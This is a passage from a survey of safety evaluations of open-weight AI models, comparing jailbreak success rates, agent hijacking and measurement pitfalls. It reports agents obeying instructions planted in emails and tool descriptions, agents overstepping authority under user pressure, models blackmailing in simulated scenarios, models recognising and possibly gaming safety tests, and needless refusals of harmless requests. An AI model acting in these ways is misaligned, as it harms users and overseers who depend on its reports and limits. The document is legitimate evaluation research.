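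Plain requests can also produce different results in different tests. *Mind the Gap* (2025) had to discard 12 of 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests because gpt-oss-20b did not refuse them, but Neuwinger and colleagues measured 0% compliance on HarmBench's 200 standard requests in English. *Mind the Gap* set the model to low reasoning effort, which may have given it less chance to apply its policy. Its random sample may also have included requests outside the standard set, such as those about copyright.

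### gpt-oss-120b as an agent

The largest published test of gpt-oss as an agent is in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), which built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In direct attacks, the user is the attacker, while in indirect attacks, instructions planted in emails, tool descriptions and other material try to hijack the agent. Software checks the simulated service afterwards and counts an attack as successful only if it fully achieved the harmful goal.

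In these tests, a framework, also called a harness, gives the model tools and carries out its commands. The table compares gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's closed models, in two frameworks.

| Model and framework | Direct attacks, ASR | Indirect attacks, ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
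| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |

Direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 10.0% of the time on browser tasks and 70.0% of the time on tasks involving a computer's files. Indirect attacks on the file tasks succeeded 32.8% of the time.

Gpt-oss-120b had lower overall rates than GPT-5.2 in the same framework, but this is not evidence that it is safer. It failed at almost two-thirds of ordinary tasks, and Chen and colleagues observed that it went along with most attacks but often could not carry them out. A more capable model that complied as often would have done more damage.

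The attacks may have been unusually well suited to OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had already worked on a trial agent, and their example is GPT-5.1 running in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Attacks developed against a different agent might have succeeded less often against gpt-oss. The "direct" attacks were also more than plain requests. Almost all agents refused when Chen and colleagues gave them the harmful goals without any such attack.

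### Why refusals in chat don't carry over

In a chat, the harm is usually visible in the words, as with a request for instructions to make a weapon. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look normal. For example, looking up customer records, attaching a file and sending an email are routine office tasks, and together they are data theft only if the recipient should not have the file. Chen and colleagues found agents relatively good at refusing to write prohibited content and much worse at recognising this kind of risk. The refusal tests in OpenAI's model card measure what the model writes, so they could not have revealed the problem.

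The timing of a refusal also matters more for an agent, because refusing after an email has been sent doesn't undo the harm. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, Chen and colleagues often saw GPT models carry out a harmful action and then refuse. They suspect that the framework encourages models to issue several commands at once, before considering the consequences of each. GPT-5.2's ASR for direct attacks was 20 points lower in OpenClaw, which supports the idea that frameworks matter.

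The instruction hierarchy may add to the difficulty. OpenAI's format puts descriptions of a developer's tools in the developer message, which outranks the user's. If an attacker alters a description, the planted instruction could therefore outrank the user's instructions. Attacks through tools succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.1% for GPT-5.2 in the same framework, even though gpt-oss-120b was much worse at completing tasks.

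*Quant Fever* reports that, even without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b agents behaved riskily about 70% of the time when a harmless request included a numerical target. It also reports that one kind of attack that used prompt injection succeeded 70% to 80% of the time.

### Comparison with R1, before and after alteration

As released, gpt-oss is almost certainly harder to jailbreak than R1. OpenAI measured unsafe rates of 4% or less for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek measured 85.9% for R1 without filters, but the two companies used different prompts and judges. CAISI's rates of 8% for the US models, including gpt-oss, and 94% for R1-0528 are better evidence, because CAISI tested both. The Chicago team, which had no stake in either company, also found gpt-oss-20b very resistant.

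It is harder to say how much of this comes from the written policy. OpenAI also filtered its training data, trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy and may have done more safety training than DeepSeek. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made the gpt-oss models more resistant to jailbreaks, as one would expect if they apply the policy in their reasoning traces. The forged-policy attacks also suggest that the models apply the policy, since such attacks would be unlikely to work on a model that ignored policies. A proper test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same harmful requests, with the written policy for only one of them.

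Whatever its source, the advantage disappears when someone alters the weights, as OpenAI showed using reinforcement learning. An attacker would not need OpenAI's resources to remove refusals alone, since ordinary fine-tuning has removed them from other open models. The altered gpt-oss-120b was at least as capable as R1-0528 in OpenAI's biology tests.

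## Qwen, Kimi, GLM and newer DeepSeek models compared

Z.ai's GLM models ranked above the other Chinese open models in three tests of AI agents in 2026. Results for the other families were much less consistent. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the least safe of seven Chinese models in a 2025 chat test, yet a year later Alibaba's Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

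### Seven Chinese models on CNSafe

Ying and colleagues tested five models besides R1 and V3 on the Chinese version of CNSafe. The last column shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across the benchmark's four scored categories.

| Model | Developer | Open weights | Reasoning model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | No | No | 3.6% |
| Hunyuan-turbo | Tencent | No | No | 3.9% |
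| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | No | No | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Yes | No | 9.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | ByteDance | No | No | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | 22.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | Yes | Yes | 26.6% |

The three open models are among the four worst, but the test can't show that openness is the reason, because both reasoning models are open and the closed models may have had filters around them. The two Alibaba models are 23 points apart, so the developer alone doesn't predict the result. Discrimination was the weakest category for most models. QwQ-32B gave unsafe responses to 36.2% of discrimination requests, Doubao to 26.3% and Qwen-Max to 3.9%.

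With jailbreaks added, QwQ-32B was again the worst of the five additional models, and its ASR exceeded 85% in nine categories. Hunyuan's average ASR was 1.9%, lower than its rate on plain requests. Either a filter that recognises common jailbreaks or training against them could explain this unusual drop.

### The K2-Horizon comparison

In November 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in the United Arab Emirates, released six open models called K2-Horizon. They are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), compares the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat, and with those two and GLM-5.2 on agent tasks.

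The chat test has 88 English tasks from 65 existing datasets, including HarmBench, with up to 200 prompts per task. Each model gave 16,458 scored responses. GPT-5.6 Terra judged only the final answers. For refusal tasks, it identified any harmful content in a response before comparing it with the request. This order makes the judge less likely to mark a refusal as harmful because the prompt was shocking, or to pass a harmful answer because it opened with a disclaimer.

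Of K2-Horizon, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, K2-Horizon was the best at refusing openly harmful requests, scoring 97.6%. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of K2-Horizon in longer conversations (97.5% against 97.0%) and did better on bias, on cybersecurity and privacy, and on answering harmless requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored below K2-Horizon overall and was clearly weaker against jailbreaks.

The institute chose these tasks, ran them and graded its own model, so the model's narrow leads deserve some caution. Four additional tests concern the UAE, the institute's home country. K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests about UAE institutions and public figures, and both rivals refused 96.0%. That is a difference of seven refusals on 200 prompts, and the institute had more reason than Moonshot or DeepSeek to prepare for this subject.

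The agent results are easier to trust because they don't make the institute's model look good. All four models used the same tools in closed environments, on tasks adapted from five earlier benchmarks. GPT-4o read the full record of each run and rated, from 0 to 3, how far the agent had helped with the harmful goal. The first two rows of the table give the share of runs rated 2 or 3, where the agent provided help someone could act on.

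| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, direct requests (194 tasks) | 22.7% | 25.3% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmful help, planted instructions (40 tasks) | 45.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57 tasks) | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

The institute warns that results on another 20 tasks, which built up to harm over several rounds, barely depended on the model. On the other 234 harmful tasks, GLM-5.2 gave harmful help in 62, Kimi K3 in 73, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and K2-Horizon in 91 each. GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too large to be due to chance, but Kimi K3's difference from either could be due to chance.

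GLM-5.2 also completed fewer harmless tasks than the others, so some of its good result might come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them. Refusals must also account for some of it, because GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of the direct requests, compared with 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The widest gap was on harmful tasks involving a computer's files, where GLM-5.2 refused 85% and K2-Horizon refused 30%.

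Strong refusal performance in chat did not carry over to agent tasks. K2-Horizon scored 97.6% on openly harmful chat requests but fully refused only 58.2% of direct requests as an agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse than K2-Horizon in chat but matched it as an agent, so chat rankings are a poor guide to which model is safer with tools.

### Agents under pressure to overstep

An agent can also do damage when nobody has asked for anything criminal. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exceed their authority or ignore warning signs when a user pushes them to finish a job. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show a fire inspection is still outstanding. The user mentions a deadline and presses the agent to finalise the permit anyway.

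People wrote 112 of the 1,072 scenarios, and GPT-5.4 generated the rest from those examples. GPT-5.4 also played the pushy user and served as the main judge, and three other models judged the runs as a check. Each agent faced every scenario twice, once after being told it was trusted to work independently and once after a warning about safety and the limits of its role. That makes 2,144 runs per agent, each lasting up to four turns.

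The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Both Claude models stayed below 10%, GLM-5.1 had the next lowest rate, and Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80%. The table gives more exact rates for the 224 runs per model that used the human-written scenarios. These scenarios were somewhat harder, with an average unsafe rate of 53.6%.

| Model | Open weights | Unsafe runs | Legitimate task at least partly done | Needless refusals |
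|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 45.1% | 33.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | No | 55.8% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | 58.9% | 42.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 63.8% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 65.6% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
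| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | Yes | 68.8% | 33.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 83.5% | 22.8% | 6.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | No | 88.4% | 27.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

GLM-5.1 made progress on more of the legitimate tasks than any other model, so neither incompetence nor excessive caution explains its low rate. The Claude models were even safer, but they refused needlessly two to three times as often as GLM-5.1.

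The judgments behind this table are too uncertain to rank models a few points apart, though they can support the 43-point gap between GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two people who labelled the same 160 runs agreed on 80% of them, and individual human labels matched GPT-5.4's 78% of the time.

Four turns may also be too few to show how an agent behaves over a long task. When Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios on five models with up to ten turns, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The increase was largest, from 62.9% to 80.0%, in scenarios where small errors build up over many steps.

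### Hijacking GLM-5.2

CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and none succeeded. The model acted as an agent in a simulated office, and the attacks arrived through emails, calendar events and documents. Each was meant to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks.

CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks against each model it tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models, which included versions of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, and only the US models ran with filters.

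CAISI's result of zero is hard to reconcile with the *K2-Horizon* agent test, in which planted instructions led GLM-5.2 to give harmful help in 18 of 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from 31% to 60%. The two tests used different attacks and tasks. CAISI's agent handled office documents, whereas the institute's agents also browsed the web, wrote code and managed files. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 against publicly known attacks, which would help much less against unfamiliar ones. CAISI's result therefore doesn't show that a company can safely let GLM-5.2 handle strangers' emails unsupervised.

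### Qwen3.5's uneven scores

Qwen3.5 has the highest scores for resisting jailbreaks in aiXamine, published in August 2026. Deniz and colleagues used three kinds of attack: manipulative instructions and role-play, requests written in code or cipher, and an attacking language model that keeps rewriting its prompt. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted. The last column shows how often it answered harmless requests that look unsafe, from the OR-Bench set.

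| Model | All three attacks | Rewriting attack alone | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5% | 99% | 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5% | 96% | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9% | 88% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.4% | 20% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 51.8% | 11% | 77.2% |

Qwen3.5's resistance to attacks partly reflects excessive caution, since it also refused more than half of the harmless requests. gpt-oss-120b refused an even larger share, which supports developers' complaints that it is too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack and still answered most harmless requests.

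Qwen3.5-27B scored above 98% on seven of the nine tests that make up aiXamine's "safety alignment" score, but only 42.2% and 31.4% on the other two, which use OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective tool to detect hateful, violent or toxic language. R1-0528, which is much easier to jailbreak, scored 98.5% and 95.2% on those two tests. A model that is good at refusing dangerous requests can evidently still use toxic language itself.

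The uneven scores might come from the test settings as well as from training. The Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters all resisted over 98% of jailbreaks, but the 2-billion version resisted only 62.8%. The safety alignment score moves the other way, from 96.3 for the 2-billion version to 85.2 for the 4-billion one. One possible cause of these sudden changes is aiXamine's 2,048-token limit, since a response cut off before the answer could pass a jailbreak test. Publishing how many responses hit the limit would show whether it affected the scores. Qwen3.5-27B's refusals are probably mostly real, though, because it also complied with only 0.5% of plain HarmBench requests in tests by Neuwinger and colleagues.

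### Do the tests agree?

The table puts the comparisons side by side. The last column covers only models with open weights.

| Source and date | Setting | Cases per model | Judge or measure | Open models, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, 2025 | Chat, plain requests in Chinese | About 2,900 | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2026 | Agents under pressure | 2,144 runs (order from 224) | GPT-5.4, checked by three other models | GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama-3.3-70B |
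| CAISI, July 2026 | Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks, plus an automated search | Whether the agent did any of the attacker's task | GLM-5.2 ahead of the others |
| Deniz and colleagues, August 2026 | Chat, jailbreaks in English | Three attack types, based on 522 requests | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Llama-3.3-70B |
| *K2-Horizon*, November 2026 | Chat, mostly single requests in English | 16,458 responses | GPT-5.6 Terra | K2-Horizon ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mixed against Kimi K3 |
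| *K2-Horizon*, November 2026 | Agents | 254 harmful tasks | GPT-4o, with people for 20 tasks | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, then DeepSeek-V4-Flash and K2-Horizon about level |

GLM's lead is the most reliable result here. Three organisations in three different countries found it using different scenarios and judges, and none of these organisations makes GLM. The result applies only to agents, since no chat test in the table includes a GLM model.

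The order of DeepSeek and Kimi is much less settled. DeepSeek was slightly ahead in June and Kimi in November, but the tests used different versions and both gaps could be due to chance. Alibaba's models have no consistent rank. QwQ-32B came last in 2025, Qwen3.5 came first at resisting jailbreaks, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked in the middle when tested as an agent. Alibaba trained its Qwen models in different ways, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

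### Which families improved

Few of these comparisons use the same test on an older and a newer model from the same family, which is necessary to show that the family has improved.

The most direct evidence is on DeepSeek's models. Jia and colleagues found DeepSeek-V4-Pro safer than V3.2 over their full set of scenarios. On the human-written scenarios, V4-Pro was unsafe in 132 of 224 runs and V3.2 in 143, a modest improvement that could be due to chance. In FAR.AI's test, the public jailbreak written for V3.2 also worked on V4-Pro, so there is no good evidence that DeepSeek's newer models are much harder to jailbreak.

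Alibaba's models seem to have improved much more, from QwQ-32B's failures under jailbreaks in 2025 to Qwen3.5's near-perfect scores in 2026. Those results come from different tests in different languages, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Testing Qwen3.5 on CNSafe would allow a direct comparison.

These tests show GLM in a strong position in 2026, but they don't show a trend because none of them includes a GLM model from 2025. They don't show a trend for Kimi either. Kimi K2 was unsafe in 68.8% of runs in one agent test, and Kimi K3 gave harmful help in 34.6% of harmful tasks in another, but the lower figure isn't evidence of progress because the tests measure different things.

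A newer model isn't always safer. K2-Horizon and its predecessor, K2-V2, both average 90.1% on the institute's own chat test. The newer model's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 96.7% to 91.8%, while its score for answering harmless requests rose from 63.7% to 80.0%. The institute presents this as a trade-off and cautions against calling either version safer.

### Open against closed

Anthropic's two Claude models account for the closed models' better average safety in the test by Jia and colleagues. On the human-written scenarios, the five open models were unsafe in 60% of runs and the seven closed ones in 49%. Without the Claude models, the closed average rises to 68%. Jia and colleagues also conclude that openness alone doesn't explain how safe a model is.

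The jailbreak scores in aiXamine show no clear divide between open and closed models either. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the closed ones resisted between 47% and 98% of attacks and the open ones between 48% and 99%. But the comparison leaves out the closed companies' best models, so it doesn't show that open models have caught up with them. The entry labelled "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a Flash model, all smaller and cheaper versions.

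CAISI's adaptive hijacking test better supports the claim that open models trail closed ones. Even GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed US models, though filters could explain some or all of that gap.

The developer seems to matter more than openness. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both open Chinese models from 2026, are 43 points apart in the test by Jia and colleagues, while the open and closed averages are 11 points apart. Within a family, size matters less than one might expect. K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter version scored 89.5% on the chat test, and the 375-billion version scored 90.1%. All six sizes were also weak on agent tasks involving code and files, which suggests that the institute's training method is the cause.

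Even so, a developer's name is only a rough guide to a model's safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was unsafe in 83.5% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 45.1%, a gap nearly as wide as that between GLM and DeepSeek. Results for Alibaba's models vary just as much. Someone choosing an open model needs results for that exact version in the kind of work it will do.

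## Disputes over how these models were tested

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 refused 4% of the harmless prompts in one run of a test and appeared to refuse 70% in another. The first run used a copy of the published weights hosted by another company, Together. The second used Moonshot's own service, where a filter returned blank replies to most of the prompts, and the scoring counted these as refusals. Many disputes about tests of open reasoning models concern choices like these, some of which change what the findings mean.

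### Bare weights and filtered services

In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran open models without filters and compared them with US models that had their public filters on. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

Testing the bare weights shows what someone who downloads the model can do with it, and the results stay valid if DeepSeek changes the filter on its hosted service. Testing the hosted service is more relevant to people who use only DeepSeek's app or website.

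In DeepSeek's own test, its filter cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. CAISI's finding that R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken requests may therefore greatly overstate the risk on DeepSeek's website. But a hosted service isn't always safer, since FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time through DeepSeek's official API.

Filters can also make a test understate what a model knows. Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions, and it scored 26.4%, about the score expected from guessing. A filter had blocked 757 of the questions. On the remaining 516, Claude scored 65.1%.

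CAISI's gap of 94% to 8% is a sound comparison of running R1-0528 privately with using US models as their developers supply them. It is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model, although one of the US models, gpt-oss, also has public weights.

### One attack or any of thirty

Attackers can try more than one jailbreak, so testers have to decide how to count several. Suppose a tester has 30 jailbreaks, each of which works on a random 10% of requests. If the tester reports the rate for a single jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. If a request counts as broken when any of the 30 works, the ASR is much higher:

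1 − (1 − 0.10)³⁰ = 0.96, or 96%

This calculation assumes that the jailbreaks succeed independently. Several may work on the same poorly defended requests, which would lower the total. If all 30 worked on the same requests, both methods would give 10%.

CAISI reports results for the jailbreak that works best on each model, which avoids most of this inflation but can introduce a smaller error. If each of 30 jailbreaks has a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries them all on the same 30 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 22% by luck alone. CAISI guards against this in its hijacking test by using separate scenarios to select and measure attacks. It describes no such split for its jailbreak test, so those rates may be somewhat too high, but not by enough to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

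The counting method can also make one attack look better than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival attack. The first attack produced 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the second produced a single response. If a request draws a harmful answer on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%.

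Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B a set of plain requests, each 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Cisco's 100% for R1 is the share of requests for which an algorithm eventually found a jailbreak, whereas DeepSeek's 85.9% is the share of all responses that were unsafe. Neither figure confirms the other, even though they are close. Cisco's measure is more relevant to an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, and DeepSeek's to one who gets only one try, for example with an email meant to hijack an agent.

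Testers also have to choose between known attacks and new ones. CAISI argues for developing attacks against each model, because real attackers look for a new system's particular weaknesses. In its experiments, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the earlier version, but the attack success rate rose sharply when CAISI wrote attacks specifically for the upgraded model.

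### Errors by the judge

Even a fairly accurate LLM judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues express the rate a tester should expect to measure as:

Measured ASR = (C × true ASR) + (F × (1 − true ASR))

Here C is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because C is 76% and F is 16% for the first model, while C is 90% and F is 30% for the second.

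Differences like this can arise because models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that judges favour their own outputs. DeepSeek's safety report used one version of GPT-4o as a judge and tested another, so this bias could have affected its results.

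The formula also implies that the measured ASR can't differ from the true one by more than the judge's overall error rate. DeepSeek found over 95% agreement between its judge and human labels, so two equally safe models should appear at most about 10 points apart. Judge errors could therefore account for all of R1's 3.2-point gap from GPT-4o on direct questions, but they could account for the 55.5-point gap under jailbreaks only if the judge was wrong about more than a quarter of the responses.

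This limit assumes that the judge is about equally accurate on every model, and an overall agreement figure can't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of jailbreak. A tester who knows C and F can estimate the true rate by subtracting F from the measured ASR and dividing the result by C − F.

Judges also make mistakes when they see only part of a response. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses and found that the model identified the scenario as a test in every one. As judges, GPT-5.4 detected this in 93 responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to a 6,000-character limit on what the judges saw. Because Agarwal found awareness in all 100 responses, this check can't measure how often the judges would report awareness that isn't there.

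Testers disagree about whether to judge the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. Including the trace makes sense only if users can read it. The choice changed R1's HarmBench score by 23 points in DeepSeek's test. Scoring only final answers is fairer when the comparison includes a model whose trace is hidden or doesn't exist.

### Compliance without useful help

A model can comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer, and even an answer that scores highly on StrongREJECT can be wrong.

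Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". In cyber and biology tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the answers. FAR.AI, by contrast, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore likely to overstate the usefulness of jailbroken answers more for GLM-5.2 than for V4-Pro.

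Some attacks can also look more effective than they are because the judge misclassifies the model's output. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreaks made of meaningless strings of characters may cause a model to produce invented or irrelevant text, and cite evidence that common judges sometimes count such text as a success. People checked the apparent successes in the tests by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, so this problem is unlikely to explain R1's 100% attack success rate.

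### Ranking models by attack success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, argue that many rankings based on attack success rate (ASR) are unsound. Two rates support a ranking only if both measure the same thing accurately. They compare some published rankings to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that testing more patients would not make fair.

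Some of the prompts may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that, of the set's ten prompts about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of the whole set without any jailbreak, but those rates are not alarming given what the prompts ask for.

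Similar doubts apply to some findings about open reasoning models. HarmBench can count song lyrics as a safety failure, and CNSafe includes political content that many people outside China would not consider harmful. Both tests still have some value, but a total score can hide how a model did in the category that matters to a particular user.

Agarwal's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that a single ranking can mislead. V4-Pro was the safest of four models on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, scoring 0.032 against 0.048 for Kimi K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on V4-Pro at least 98% of the time in every area. Agarwal describes the StrongREJECT run as a test of jailbreak robustness, but Kimi K3's run used 313 prompts, the number of plain requests in the set, so it probably included no jailbreaks. If so, the results are compatible, because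 FAR.AI also found that V4-Pro refused plain requests.

The critique applies less to comparisons within one study that uses the same prompts, attacks and judge for every model. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of R1 with V3 meets most of these conditions, as does Microsoft's comparison of R1 with its retrained version. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt tests meant only to show that a failure is possible. FAR.AI's finding that a public jailbreak works on V4-Pro is useful even without a comparison to another model.

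### Temperature, compression and reasoning

Temperature matters more when a tester makes many attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings on Llama 2, the attack success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. A higher temperature made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes. Cisco's choice of temperature 0 therefore probably matters less than the number of jailbreaks its algorithm could try.

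For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, including temperature, system prompt and maximum reasoning. Using these settings avoids choosing ones that make a model look bad, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when a company writes its own system prompt. FAR.AI, for instance, got past V4-Pro's refusals with a false claim of authorisation placed partly in the system prompt.

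CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check that compression and configuration had not caused errors. Those benchmarks cover science and mathematics, so matching scores don't show that compression left the model's refusals unchanged. In one earlier test, compressing a decensored version of R1 brought back political refusals.

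The Kimi K3 audit suggests that reasoning and filters may have large effects, but it can't separate their effects. The table compares the two set-ups with three other models. Each model acted in a simulated scenario that gave it a reason to blackmail someone. The honesty score (MASK) measures whether a model stays truthful under pressure.

| Model and set-up | Blackmail | Honesty, from 0 to 1 | Wrote that it was being tested |
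|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service, reasoning on | 4% | 0.94 | 69% |
| Kimi K3, hosted by Together, reasoning off | 22% to 26% | 0.51 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 0.43 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 | 61% |

Agarwal concludes that the filter and the reasoning trace each change the results materially. The blank replies show that the filter caused the refusals of harmless prompts. For blackmail and honesty, the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so the audit doesn't show which one mattered. Running the same hosted weights without a filter, with reasoning on and then off, would isolate the effect of reasoning.

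### Models that recognise a test

A safety score can be too favourable if a model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports findings by Neo Research that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes one case in which V4 Pro's reasoning trace included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

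Agarwal found such remarks from V4-Pro in only 1% of runs. Both results can be right, because a model may recognise one test and not another. Kimi K3 seemed to recognise the specific test it was taking. Of the 100 responses Agarwal read, 42 contained the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of a published set of scenarios, and 53 mentioned Anthropic, their source.

It is less clear that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. With reasoning off, Kimi K3 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs but still resorted to blackmail in about a quarter. In another scenario, it recognised the test in only 36% of runs but never leaked information. GPT-4o never mentioned a test and rarely blackmailed anyone. These comparisons can't settle the question, because the scenarios and models differ in other ways, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

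Test awareness is unlikely to have made R1 look more dangerous than it is, because a model that detects a test is more likely to refuse than to comply. Chow also reports that Chinese models showed almost no test awareness until a few months before June 2026, so it probably had little effect on results from early 2025. It is a more serious problem for new models with good scores, especially on public tests that may have been in their training data.

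### Security firms and developers

Several early results on R1 came from security firms with products to sell. Qualys (2025), for example, reported that DeepSeek's model failed 61% of 891 assessments in one part of its testing and more than half of its jailbreak tests. The headline named the company's own product, TotalAI.

Researchers with no commercial interest in the results also found R1 less safe than leading closed models, though by smaller margins than security firms reported. A security firm's commercial interest therefore seems more likely to affect which tests it runs and publicises than whether the failures are real.

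Developers who grade their own models have an incentive to rate them as safe. Chae and colleagues found that model cards often leave out how the developer tested for safety, and that popular models were no better documented than others. High demand therefore doesn't seem to push developers to disclose more.

DeepSeek's report on R1 is relatively transparent. It describes the tests, publishes the filter's review prompt and reports some very poor results. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's failures, so the 85.9% unsafe rate without the filter is more believable than the favourable 4.3% with it. Huawei's claim of nearly 100% success for its retrained R1 deserves more caution because Huawei published neither its prompts nor a baseline.

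### The argument over CAISI's DeepSeek report

NIST published CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST says CAISI did the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to test advanced Chinese models. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring US "dominance" of international standards.

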